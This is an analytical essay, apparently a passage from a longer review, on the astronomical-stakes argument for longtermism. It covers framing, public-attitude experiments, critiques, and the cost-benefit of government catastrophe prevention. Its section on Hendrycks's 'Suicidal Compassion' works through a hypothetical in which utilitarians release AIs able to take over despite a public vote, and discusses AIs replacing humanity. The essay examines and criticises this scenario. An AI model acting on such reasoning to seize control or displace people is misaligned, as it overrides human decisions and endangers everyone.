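If Surviving is 80 percent and Flourishing is 10 percent, raising Flourishing by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising Surviving by one. Cutting the 90-point shortfall in Flourishing by a hundredth is worth 36 times as much as cutting the 20 percent risk of catastrophe by a hundredth.

The ratios measure the potential gain, but not how much of it anyone can achieve. MacAskill says that if the case fails, it is probably because people can achieve too little. People can fund vaccines or alignment research on their own, but laws on AI rights or the ownership of space require agreement from others who may not care. The work might also come too late if superintelligence arrives within about three years.

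In the 2026 *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one reader objected that the series assumes the future will be good by default. The reader thought that if our descendants change themselves as radically as the series predicts, their world should look neutral to us on average. Moorhouse answered that he and MacAskill had left out bad futures to keep the argument focused, and that they did not think such futures very unlikely. MacAskill's supplement states the assumption openly, and its formula depends on it.

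Another reader agreed that few futures come close to the best one, but questioned whether to aim for them. Since MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect us to miss, the reader suggested improving our institutions and moral judgment and aiming for a better future within easier reach. Which aim is better depends on the odds. Suppose the best future is worth 100, a failed attempt to reach it leaves us with 1, and steady improvement would reliably bring us to 3. Aiming for the best future is then better if it has more than about a 2 percent chance of success. Nobody knows the odds to within a few percentage points, and much of what MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend, such as more moral reflection before any permanent decision, would improve our institutions and moral judgment whichever aim we chose.

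Moorhouse also warned against reading the percentages too gloomily. A world like ours without any harm or pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, but its joy and freedom would still be real.

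## How the framing persuades and whom

*Astronomical Waste* opens by saying that "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms". People build rooms for someone to use, so an empty one suggests that somebody is missing, although most of space has never had an occupant. In the same sentence, Bostrom calls the universe's usable energy "our great common endowment". A donor leaves an endowment to particular people for a purpose, so the word implies that the stars belong to us and are going to waste if we don't use them.

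The wording presents an absence as a loss, which assumes the third step of the argument, that lives count even if they would otherwise never exist. Someone with a person-affecting view could describe the same scene as suns shining on rocks, with nobody worse off. Bostrom later states his moral assumptions and devotes a section to people who reject them, but readers see the image first.

He also counts the loss by the second, which connects a cosmic process to the reader's own time. At his rate of 10²⁹ lives a second, 6 × 10³¹ possible lives are lost in the ten minutes someone might spend reading the paper. The device is memorable, but it supports acting quickly, which he argues against.

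In the passage about tears in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes out 10⁵⁸ as a 1 followed by 58 zeros. The long row of zeros makes the number's size more visible than scientific notation does, where 10⁵⁸ looks much like 10⁵². But 10⁵² written out would be only six zeros shorter, so readers can see that the number is huge but not how huge.

The tears attach a feeling to the number. Bostrom writes that they could refill the oceans every second for "a hundred billion billion millennia", a span nobody can picture. With ordinary drops of about a twentieth of a milliliter, they would last about a hundred times longer. Correcting the figure makes no difference to the image, just as a hundred times more birds made almost no difference to the shoppers in Atlanta.

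Then he asks the reader to help "make sure these truly are tears of joy". The "we" in that sentence includes the reader and places them at the point in history where the outcome is still open. He also admits that the tears might not be joyful, which is unusually candid for a slogan. Pablo Stafforini quotes the passage on his website without the calculation behind it.

### Converts and doubters

When the passage reappeared on LessWrong in March 2026, one commenter, who had first read it in 2019, credited it with showing that the long-term future matters astronomically more than anything on Earth this millennium. Other commenters questioned how much anyone should conclude from such figures, and the first commenter later added a qualification.

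Another admirer praised the line about energy decaying into entropy and remembered the loss from delay, writing that every second of it loses entire galaxies. Ord's figure is far lower, with about one galaxy becoming unreachable every four months.

A third commenter imagined that every grain of sand on Earth was another Earth, and that someone spent a year examining each grain on all of them. The commenter thought this would take about a billionth of the endowment. Earth's beaches have very roughly 10¹⁹ grains, so the task would take 10³⁸ years. A billionth of 10⁵⁸ century-long lives is 10⁵¹ years, which is ten trillion times as long, so even people who enjoy these numbers can't judge their size by intuition.

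One doubter thought the figures make a subject we know very little about seem quantifiable, since future minds might live in swarms with no clear individuals to count. Another said that the endowment, the doomsday argument and the idea that we live in a simulation had moved their sense of cosmic importance up and down by 60 orders of magnitude. In an old post mentioned in the thread, Wei Dai asks whether the potential waste in our universe is too small to care about. Our endowment looks vast beside the Earth, but it can look tiny beside those of much larger universes, if such universes are possible.

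People who comment on LessWrong are a poor guide to anyone else. Experiments give a better idea of how the public reacts.

### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the difference between the second and third as finding extinction uniquely bad.

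Some participants saw a different version. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile but killed nobody. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth described a very long future for survivors that would be "better than today in every conceivable way". The table shows what share of the participants who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. A dash means the researchers didn't use that version with that group.

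| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% of 213 | 19% of 144 | 37% of 65 | 86% of 28 |
| Zebras | 44% of 221 | 35% of 159 | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% of 208 | 29% of 153 | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% of 193 | 39% of 147 | – | – |
| Long, very good future | 77% of 215 | 67% of 157 | 77% of 82 | 95% of 37 |

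The samples across all versions were 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Among the British and American adults, every difference from the plain version was statistically significant except the American result for sterilization.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people asked the plain question think mainly of the victims, and that many haven't considered what else would be lost. That conclusion fits the results and helps the argument's supporters, because a few sentences about the future were enough to reverse the majority view. But none of the versions mentions other planets, digital minds or how many people the future might hold. The last version also describes extinction more vividly, as the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture, and treats the good future as certain. Someone could find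 extinction uniquely bad because music and science would end, without thinking that the loss grows in proportion to the number of future lives lost.

An earlier survey in the same paper suggests that many people reach that conclusion for a different reason. Its 183 American respondents rated whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and their average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to undecided. Those who agreed were somewhat more likely to find extinction bad (a correlation of 0.22), but expecting a better future was more strongly correlated with that view (0.51).

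### From judgment to priorities

People can also think extinction would be terrible without making its prevention their top priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that 63 percent of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes.

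The average doesn't show how divided people were. The ranks they gave extinction had a standard deviation of 2.73, compared with about 2.3 if they had chosen ranks from 1 to 8 at random, so many of them must have put extinction near the top and many others near the bottom.

Few participants thought the risk of extinction was negligible. The median American put the chance within a century at 5 percent but said it would have to reach 30 percent to become the top priority. For the median Chinese participant, the figures were 15 and 40 percent.

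Coleman and colleagues then tried two ways of changing people's minds. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk to a city of a million people, so that the world's population would seem larger by comparison. This lowered the median probability of extinction at which participants would make preventing it the top priority from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. But it hardly changed their preferences when they had to choose between reducing extinction risk and addressing issues such as healthcare.

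In the other experiment, some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to "shut up and multiply", which means multiplying probabilities by stakes. Most of them could do it afterward, but the training didn't change their priorities. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent, compared with 12 percent among participants without the training.

The data give some reason to doubt the researchers' suggestion that priorities may be relatively fixed. On a scale from −3 to +3, the untrained group in the second experiment leaned toward the other issues by 0.68, while the comparison group in the first leaned toward extinction by 0.54. The two questionnaires led up to the question differently, which may have affected the answers more than either lesson did. Neither experiment included information about the size of the possible future, so a direct test of the astronomical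 numbers is still missing.

### Small gifts and large ones

*Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) came closer to testing the argument itself. Americans read four pages of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* or watched ten minutes of a lecture by him. In the first experiment, with 1,033 people, both groups then agreed more with longtermist statements than a group that had filled in a personality questionnaire.

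In the second experiment, 969 people decided how much of a possible $10 bonus they would give to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that tries to protect humanity's long-term prospects. Readers and viewers both gave more than the comparison group, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen viewer would give more than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group roughly 55 percent of the time. In the third experiment, 844 people were asked to do tedious number searches to earn money for the same fund. People who had watched MacAskill's lecture scored 71 out of 100 for longtermist beliefs, compared with 66 for people who had watched a different philosophy lecture, but MacAskill's viewers did no more work than the other group.

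Researchers measured all this within minutes, so nobody knows if the change lasts a week. Syropoulos and colleagues also report that just under a quarter of people across their studies count as longtermists, meaning they scored high on concern for both near and distant generations.

Appeals that avoid philosophy have not clearly done better. *Responsibility to future generations*, a 2024 paper about climate change, compared five interventions, one of them longtermist. The longtermist text raised support for climate policy, but only an exercise involving a letter raised donations. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave some of 1,654 American parents AI-generated letters from the future, including letters supposedly from their own child. The letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on donations or support for climate policy.

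People care about their descendants. Good Good Good's *New study* describes surveys in which Americans cared more about future generations than other Americans assumed. But one of the survey questions covered only the next 50 generations, or 1,250 years, which is roughly a thousandth of even a million-year future.

These experiments involve small sums, and there seem to be no comparable ones with major donors. Karnofsky had heard the astronomical argument directly from MIRI but gave other reasons when he made AI risk a priority. Reasons he didn't cite may also have influenced him, and he is only one funder.

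### Messages about AI

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages that advocates could use to build public pressure for AI regulation. There were three messages each about jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The 1,063 American participants each saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs ranked first, followed by children. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

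Trippenbach and colleagues think that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have trouble with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI. Some theme also has to come last in a forced ranking, even if people find all six convincing.

Rethink Priorities, a research group that surveys opinion for effective altruists, got what looks like the opposite result. About 1,200 British adults rated several ideas and causes. AI safety, pandemic preparedness and reducing global catastrophic risk were the best liked, and longtermism was by far the least liked. About 70 percent would prefer evidence-based charitable giving, the second least popular item, to longtermism.

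The two results are compatible. The British respondents rated how much they liked each idea on a list that didn't include jobs or children, while the Americans chose what might get them to sign a petition. People can approve of work on AI safety without considering extinction the best reason to act.

The wording of Rethink Priorities' American test also put longtermism at a disadvantage. The description of longtermism stated a moral doctrine, that influencing the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time", while the description of catastrophic risk reduction named pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. Most people will find it easier to like protection from a pandemic than a claim about what matters most. Four of six prediction markets on the results were wrong, including one that gave a 72 percent chance that British respondents would like evidence-based giving more than AI safety.

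Talk of extinction doesn't put most people off. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59 percent of Americans agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed. Many of those who disagreed thought other threats were more urgent, and 23 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Such talk also doesn't seem to make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms, according to three experiments with 10,800 people reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

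### The people who took up the work

In the plain version of Parfit's comparison, 86 percent of people who put existential risk first found extinction uniquely bad, against about a fifth of the public. Only 28 people in the first group answered that version, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgment may be a key reason why people work on existential risk. People could also learn it after they join the field, from colleagues who have read Bostrom and Parfit.

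Temperament probably also affects who is persuaded. According to *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change*, people who score as longtermists are more concerned about outsiders living today and more utilitarian in their choices. The astronomical-stakes argument depends on adding up strangers' lives, so it should appeal most to people who are already inclined to reason that way.

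Even in effective altruism, where the argument is most familiar, it hasn't won everyone over. Jamie E and David_Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, reported that global poverty and AI risk were the two highest-rated causes in the movement's 2022 survey. People who accepted longtermist ideas tended to favor longtermist causes, as did people who were more deeply involved. AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*) and also surveyed effective altruists. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that the effective altruists expected their community to view longtermism favorably, but their own views varied widely and leaned slightly negative. A movement can seem more committed to an idea than its members are if each assumes the others believe it.

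Changes over time also suggest that the size of the future is not what mainly moves people. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* found that only AI risk and animal welfare had gained support since 2022, while nuclear security and other existential risks had lost support since 2020. Concern for the size of the future should have helped those other risks too, and it does little to explain the rise of animal welfare. The obvious alternative explanation for AI risk's gain is that AI became much more capable during those years. But a committed longtermist might also have moved from nuclear war to AI in response to the same progress, so the trend is suggestive at best. Most members were also hedging across causes. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* notes that at least half of them wanted significant resources for every cause on the list.

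Prominent people who argue about AI risk in public seldom disagree about the value of the future. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for the premises where each pair first diverged. About 40 percent of these basic disagreements were about causes, 26 percent were about forecasts and only 11 percent were about values.

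For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. The method detects only disagreement, so it doesn't show whether a guest who calls extinction unacceptable is thinking of eight billion lives or 10⁵⁸. But a larger number would give LeCun no reason to change his mind, because he already considers extinction unacceptable and doubts that AI will cause it.

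## The objection that the argument excuses harm and neglect

Some critics think the astronomical-stakes argument is dangerous even if its arithmetic is right. They say it makes present suffering seem almost negligible, could be used to justify atrocities, or could lead people to accept human extinction for the sake of better successors. Each charge needs different evidence, and some of the existing evidence concerns the people who make the argument rather than the argument itself.

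### Whether present suffering stops mattering

Émile Torres, a philosopher who had once defended longtermism in a book, attacked it in two essays in 2021. *Against longtermism* describes it as possibly "the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". In the other essay, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres imagines two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other very slightly raises the chance that 10¹⁴ future people will exist. The buttons are equally good by Greaves and MacAskill's arithmetic, so they would have to flip a coin to choose between them, which Torres hopes readers wouldn't do.

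The example combines two worries, that the future people might never exist and that pressing their button will almost certainly achieve nothing. If the button were certain to save a million people from a plague in the year 3000, the choice would be much harder. So the example gives us reason to doubt that possible lives count, or that we should multiply the value of an outcome by a tiny probability, but not to think that people matter less because they live later.

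Torres also quotes Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks. Bostrom lists disasters that include the Black Death, AIDS and both world wars. He calls them tragic for the people immediately affected, but says that for humankind as a whole even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He means that they made little difference to total human misery and joy and didn't determine humanity's long-term fate. His point is that humanity learned to manage such disasters by trial and error, which won't work for a disaster that nobody survives.

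The claim about totals is defensible if it is read as a claim about proportions. The Second World War killed perhaps 75 million people, less than a thousandth of everyone who has ever lived. The claim about our long-term fate is much weaker, because the war produced the atomic bomb, and the same paper counts the first atomic test as an existential risk. Someone whose family died in the war could also fairly object to the metaphor, whatever its purpose.

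In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Avital Balwit, who worked at the institute Bostrom ran, accuses Torres of selective quotation. Bostrom did call the collapse of civilization "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but his next sentence suggests that we should perhaps view both collapse and extinction as "unimaginably bad outcomes". And when he made existential risk priority number one, two, three and four, he was describing what follows "for standard utilitarians", and according to Balwit he isn't one. Torres leaves those words out. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, is at least as hostile to Bostrom and keeps them in. Torres replies in *A Harmful Idea* that Balwit was defending her boss, which is a good reason to check the quotations but doesn't make them wrong. Restoring the words clears Bostrom of endorsing the view, but the objection still applies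 to standard utilitarians.

Peter Singer is a utilitarian whose writing on poverty helped inspire effective altruism, so he can't dismiss the arithmetic as easily as Torres does. But in a 2021 column for Project Syndicate, he agreed with Torres that viewing present problems in terms of existential risk can shrink them "to almost nothing". He advises reducing extinction risk in ways that also help people alive now or soon. He thinks helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely to improve the long-run future as almost anything else, but he gives no estimate. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest total, $100 spent on AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as $100 spent on malaria nets. If Singer is right, either that figure is far too high or helping the poor has large effects on humanity's survival that nobody has measured.

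A vast future doesn't make a death from malaria any less bad, but it does change how causes rank. When money is limited, that ranking determines who gets help. Balwit replies that longtermists are only asking where a little extra money would do the most good. When she wrote, longtermist causes received about $200 million a year, while philanthropists gave $5 billion to $9 billion a year to fight climate change and the world spent about $60 billion on ice cream. She thinks almost all longtermists would want society to spend much more on climate change than it does.

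That answer works for 2021, but the theory itself sets no such limit. Suppose the value of another $100 for AI safety is inversely proportional to yearly spending, starting from $30 million a year. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest total, the extra money would do more good than malaria nets until AI safety received about $120 billion a year. On their main estimate, it would still do more good even if AI safety received the world's entire economic output. Anyone who would still keep some money for the poor has to expect returns to fall faster than this, or needs a reason that total utilitarianism doesn't supply.

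The ranking can also affect how much weight different living people get. In his 2013 thesis, Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. Torres says this supports white supremacy. Balwit answers that Beckstead considers the two lives equally valuable in themselves, and that other things are not equal, since the same donation achieves more in a poor country. She adds that while writing the thesis, he was giving thousands of dollars from a graduate student's income to fight global poverty.

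Although Beckstead's donations are good evidence about him, they are not evidence about the theory. The side effects might even favor saving lives in poor countries, where families are larger and each life saved may add more to the future population. But either way, many people will find it hard to accept that the importance of a rescue depends almost entirely on what it does for strangers in the distant future, as the theory implies.

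### Whether the argument could license atrocity

In his 2016 book, Olle Häggström imagined a government acting on Bostrom's arithmetic. The head of the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. The agency knows nothing else about him. A president who accepted Bostrom's argument might order a nuclear attack to kill everyone in Germany.

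The table shows the result of the calculation for different sizes of the future. The calculation assumes that the attack would kill 82 million people, certainly stop the lunatic and have no other effects.

| Lives at stake if humanity survives | Expected lives saved | Saved per person killed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 billion (20% risk in every century) | 50,000 | 0.0006 |
| 10¹⁴ | 100 million | 1.2 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 billion | 120 |
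| 10²⁴ | 10¹⁸ | 12 billion |

The top row uses Thorstad's simple model with ten billion lives per century. If he is right that high risks will keep returning, most of the astronomical value disappears, and so does the case for the massacre.

Häggström pointed out that destroying Germany might raise the risk of a global nuclear war by more than one in a million, but he wasn't sure world leaders could be trusted to see this. He ended up accepting that there are some things you cannot do, however much future value is at stake. Balwit says he resents critics who quote the passage as though he rejected longtermism, which he generally supports.

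Philosophers call a limit of this kind a side-constraint. Someone who adopts one is no longer a strict utilitarian, but can still believe that lowering existential risk produces the best outcomes, because that claim isn't about which means are permissible. However, many people think such constraints can be overridden if enough lives are at stake. Suppose killing is permissible if it saves at least a thousand people for each person killed. By the table's figures, this rule forbids the attack if 10¹⁶ lives are at stake and permits it if 10²⁴ are. A constraint that holds for any number of lives has to be absolute, or has to ignore very small probabilities or people who may never exist.

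A better reply from within utilitarianism is that this kind of reasoning has a terrible record. Singer recalls that Marx's vision of communism gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, and that the Nazis thought a "Thousand-Year Reich" was reason enough to exterminate or enslave people. Anyone who concludes that mass killing will secure a glorious future should therefore suspect a mistake. A utilitarian can accept this reply without adding anything to the theory, because the reply is about what will actually lead to the best outcome. It is strongest when the supposed benefit is tiny, since no president could tell whether an attack lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million or raises it. It is weaker when the evidence for the benefit is strong. If the lunatic had an even chance of success and nobody could stop him any other way, a total utilitarian would have to approve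 the attack, as would some people who aren't utilitarians.

Balwit also says that longtermists' emphasis on moral uncertainty tempers extreme actions. Whether it does depends on how someone combines the theories they are unsure about. If they multiply each theory's probability by the stakes under that theory, total utilitarianism tends to dominate, as Greaves and Ord found, and uncertainty then does little to protect the Germans. If each theory gets a vote in proportion to its probability, the theories that forbid mass killing can win. The astronomical-stakes argument gives no reason to choose voting over multiplying.

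Bostrom limits the argument with caveats that are not part of the argument itself. He calls maxipok a rule of thumb and restricts it to actions taken out of impersonal concern for humankind. Balwit credits him as one of the first to warn against acting on expected value alone. But his 2002 paper also recommends that powerful countries keep a last-resort readiness for preemptive action against an existential threat, even if it infringes on another country's sovereignty. That is far less extreme than bombing Germany on a one-in-a-million chance, and many governments claim some right to act first against a grave threat. Still, his caveats set no minimum probability that a threat must meet to justify such action.

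Balwit also replies that longtermists are unusually careful not to cause harm. Many are vegetarian or vegan, and many work to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. Singer had anticipated this reply. He doesn't suggest that any present supporter would condone atrocities, but he notes that Marx never imagined a regime governing in his name would terrorize its people. Not all early supporters were careful, either. Sam Bankman-Fried had been one of the largest funders of longtermist work, and a jury convicted him of fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. Fraud is less serious than genocide, and the verdict doesn't establish that longtermism led him to it, but his case suggests that supporters' good character is a weak safeguard.

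### Accepting extinction for better successors

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, so he takes the risk seriously. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), he argues that utilitarians at AI companies are part of the danger.

Total utilitarianism gives equal weight to equal wellbeing, whoever has it. If AIs can be conscious, and can be far happier and more numerous than people, then giving resources to them does more good than giving resources to us. Philosophers call a being that turns resources into happiness this efficiently a "utility monster". Carl Shulman and Bostrom prefer "super-beneficiary", and in a paper on digital minds they discuss a compromise where such beings get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get 0.01 percent. Hendrycks thinks the split shows which group utilitarians would save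 if they could save only one.

It also suggests that they would seldom have to choose. If sparing humanity would use one ten-thousandth of the resources, a utilitarian should spare it as long as killing everyone would lower the chance of a good future by even one part in 10,000. Killing everyone probably would lower it that much, because nobody yet knows whether AIs can feel anything, and surviving humans might discover a mistake in time to correct it.

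Hendrycks has a stronger case when the conflict is over control. He imagines that the public votes to keep humans in charge of AI, and that utilitarians see this as locking in a poor future and release AIs able to take over. Suppose human rule would achieve 10 percent of the value possible, and AI rule 50 percent. A total utilitarian would then prefer to release the AIs even if this had a 75 percent chance of killing everyone and leaving nothing of value, because the remaining 25 percent chance of achieving 50 percent gives an expected 12.5 percent. The 10 percent figure is plausible by longtermists' own standards, since MacAskill thinks that surviving futures will achieve 5 to 10 percent of their potential on average. The utilitarians in this example don't want humanity to die out, but they accept a high risk of extinction that most people would refuse.

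The evidence that people at AI companies think this way is thin. The essay's only figures are the impressions of one AI researcher, Andrew Critch, and not survey results. He thinks about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI will be morally superior, and about 5 percent because AI will be fitter to survive. Hendrycks also lists friendships, marriages and jobs that connect Anthropic's senior staff with the founders of effective altruism. But such ties don't show what anyone believes, and in AE Studio's survey even effective altruists leaned slightly against longtermism. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

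Most of the open endorsements he quotes come from accelerationists, who value intelligence and growth more than wellbeing. He considers them less dangerous. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, for example, said that extinction "would be OK" if humans really were holding the universe back, a view that doesn't depend on calculating future happiness.

Some effective altruists replied that Hendrycks's conclusion doesn't follow even for utilitarians. A misaligned superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals rather than anyone's wellbeing, so people who hope for a cosmos of happy AIs also need to solve alignment. Utilitarians might also doubt that AIs can be happy, or fear that they would suffer. This reply gives utilitarians a good reason not to rush and counts against Barnett's more relaxed view of AI successors, but it doesn't address the case where the AIs really are benevolent and the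 public still says no. Another reply was that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusions. Slave owners would also have disliked the impartial conclusion that they should free their slaves.

His alternative is a theory that makes concern for others depend on connection. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, sums it up as

S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

Here w(i) is the wellbeing of a person, animal or AI, and c(i) is the share of your identity that they carry, such as memories, values and a common history, on a scale from 0 to 1. An egoist sets c to 1 for themselves and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it to 1 for everyone. Hendrycks wants something in between, so that your child counts for more than a stranger but the stranger still counts.

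The theory divides the credit for each piece of an identity among the beings who carry it, and this is how it counts against replacing humans. Suppose a community's members carry all of its shared identity and each has a wellbeing of 1, so that S is 1. AIs then replace them and share only the most generic 1 percent of that identity. The AIs' shares add up to 0.01 however many of them there are, so if they are as well off as the people were, S falls to 0.01.

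The formula limits the effect of numbers but not of happiness. If each AI were more than 100 times as well off as the people it replaced, as a super-beneficiary might be, S would rise and eigenism would favor replacement too.

Eigenism also undercuts the astronomical-stakes argument. Under eigenism, extra lives mostly divide the same credit further, and connection fades over time, so 10⁵⁸ future lives matter little more than a few billion. An eigenist would still have a strong reason to prevent extinction, which would destroy everything the community carries. But eigenism also leads to partiality elsewhere. One critic noted that, by the paper's own rough weights, the family dog counts for about three-quarters as much as all strangers from other cultures combined. Few people would agree with that weighting, though Hendrycks presents eigenism as close to common sense.

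### Claims about the people who hold the argument

On October 5, 2026, Elon Musk posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) describes the post as recasting an old warning. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* reports that in August 2014 Musk tweeted that he hoped humans were not just a biological bootloader.

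Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, collects reactions to the post. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took it to mean that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. The post doesn't say that humans should disappear, and Musk sounded different in a podcast interview released on December 1. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), says he refused to reduce humanity to a boot program. The summary in a Chinese transcript, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), says humans may be only that, but Musk is still on "team human". In both accounts he wants people to survive as a safeguard in case digital minds fail. He talks about extending consciousness into space, which resembles the cosmic endowment vision, but he doesn't argue from expected value or total wellbeing. His post is therefore weak evidence about where the astronomical-stakes argument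 leads.

Torres sees such remarks as part of a larger ideology. According to the encyclopedia entry *Émile P. Torres*, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined "TESCREAL" for a group of related movements that includes transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the group to eugenics, and argue that its dream of utopia drives the race to build general AI while the people harmed along the way get too little attention. Gleiberman similarly calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism", and argues that talk of safety replaced optimism about technology while the goals stayed the same.

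The critics are partly right about the history, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky came to the argument through transhumanism. Sagan and Parfit did not, and an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. The label also groups people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible with people who want to stop it. The critique is strongest on the question of who decides, because a small group has defined what counts as humanity's potential without consulting most of humanity.

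Similar arguments appeared in the press in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and set off a wide debate about AI safety. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* describes the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism as absurd, and finds it troubling that so many people who warn about AI hold them, but it adds that this doesn't mean AI is fine. Strange beliefs are a reason to check someone's forecasts more carefully, but they aren't evidence of how an AI system will behave.

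Torres (2026) went further a few days later in *AI Safety, Explained*, claiming that the traditional aims of AI safety are broadly "pro-extinctionist". Torres reasons that alignment means preventing existential catastrophe, and that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes failing to create a posthuman civilization. Torres is right about the definition, but in the ordinary sense an AI is aligned if it does what its makers or humanity would want, and that could include leaving people as they are. Someone who has never heard of the cosmic endowment can want AI to be safe in that sense, to protect people already alive.

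## The case for AI risk work without the far future

Suppose that people not yet born count for nothing, and that the United States government cares only about the 340 million people who live there now. If it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved is

0.001 × 340 million = 340,000

American agencies already put a price on benefits like this when they write rules about roads or air pollution. They look at what people will pay to slightly lower their own risk of dying, or what extra wages they demand to accept a slightly higher one. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. At that price, 340,000 lives are worth $3.4 trillion, more than a tenth of what the country produces in a year.

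### What a government should pay

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a more cautious calculation of this kind. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war, they put the chance of one at 17 percent over the next century, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. On these estimates, the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

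They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. It includes prototype vaccines, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and AI safety research. They assume that the package would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The table starts with the simple calculation and adds their other assumptions one at a time, using rounded figures.

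| Assumption | Value of the 0.1-point cut |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies, 340 million people, $10 million a life | $3.4 trillion |
| 330 million people | $3.3 trillion |
| The catastrophe kills five people in nine | $1.8 trillion |
| $7 million a life | $1.3 trillion |
| The benefit comes after ten years, discounted at 7 percent a year | $646 billion |
| Only Americans alive today count | $517 billion |

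Even the last figure exceeds the cost. With inputs that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, including a cut of 0.5 points, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The weakest input is the size of the cut in risk. They defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit our present evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them, a cut of 0.1 percentage points. They call this a low bar, but 0.1 points is about a twentieth of all the risk they assign to the decade, and 0.5 points is more than a quarter, which is a lot to expect from ten years of work. On the cautious inputs, the package costs more than it is worth if the cut is smaller than about 0.06 points.

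AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemize, though AI makes up more than half of the risk. On the same cautious inputs, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by one in 65,000. Greaves and MacAskill thought the first $1 billion could lower it by one in 100,000, so the AI part of the package seems to be better value for money than the whole.

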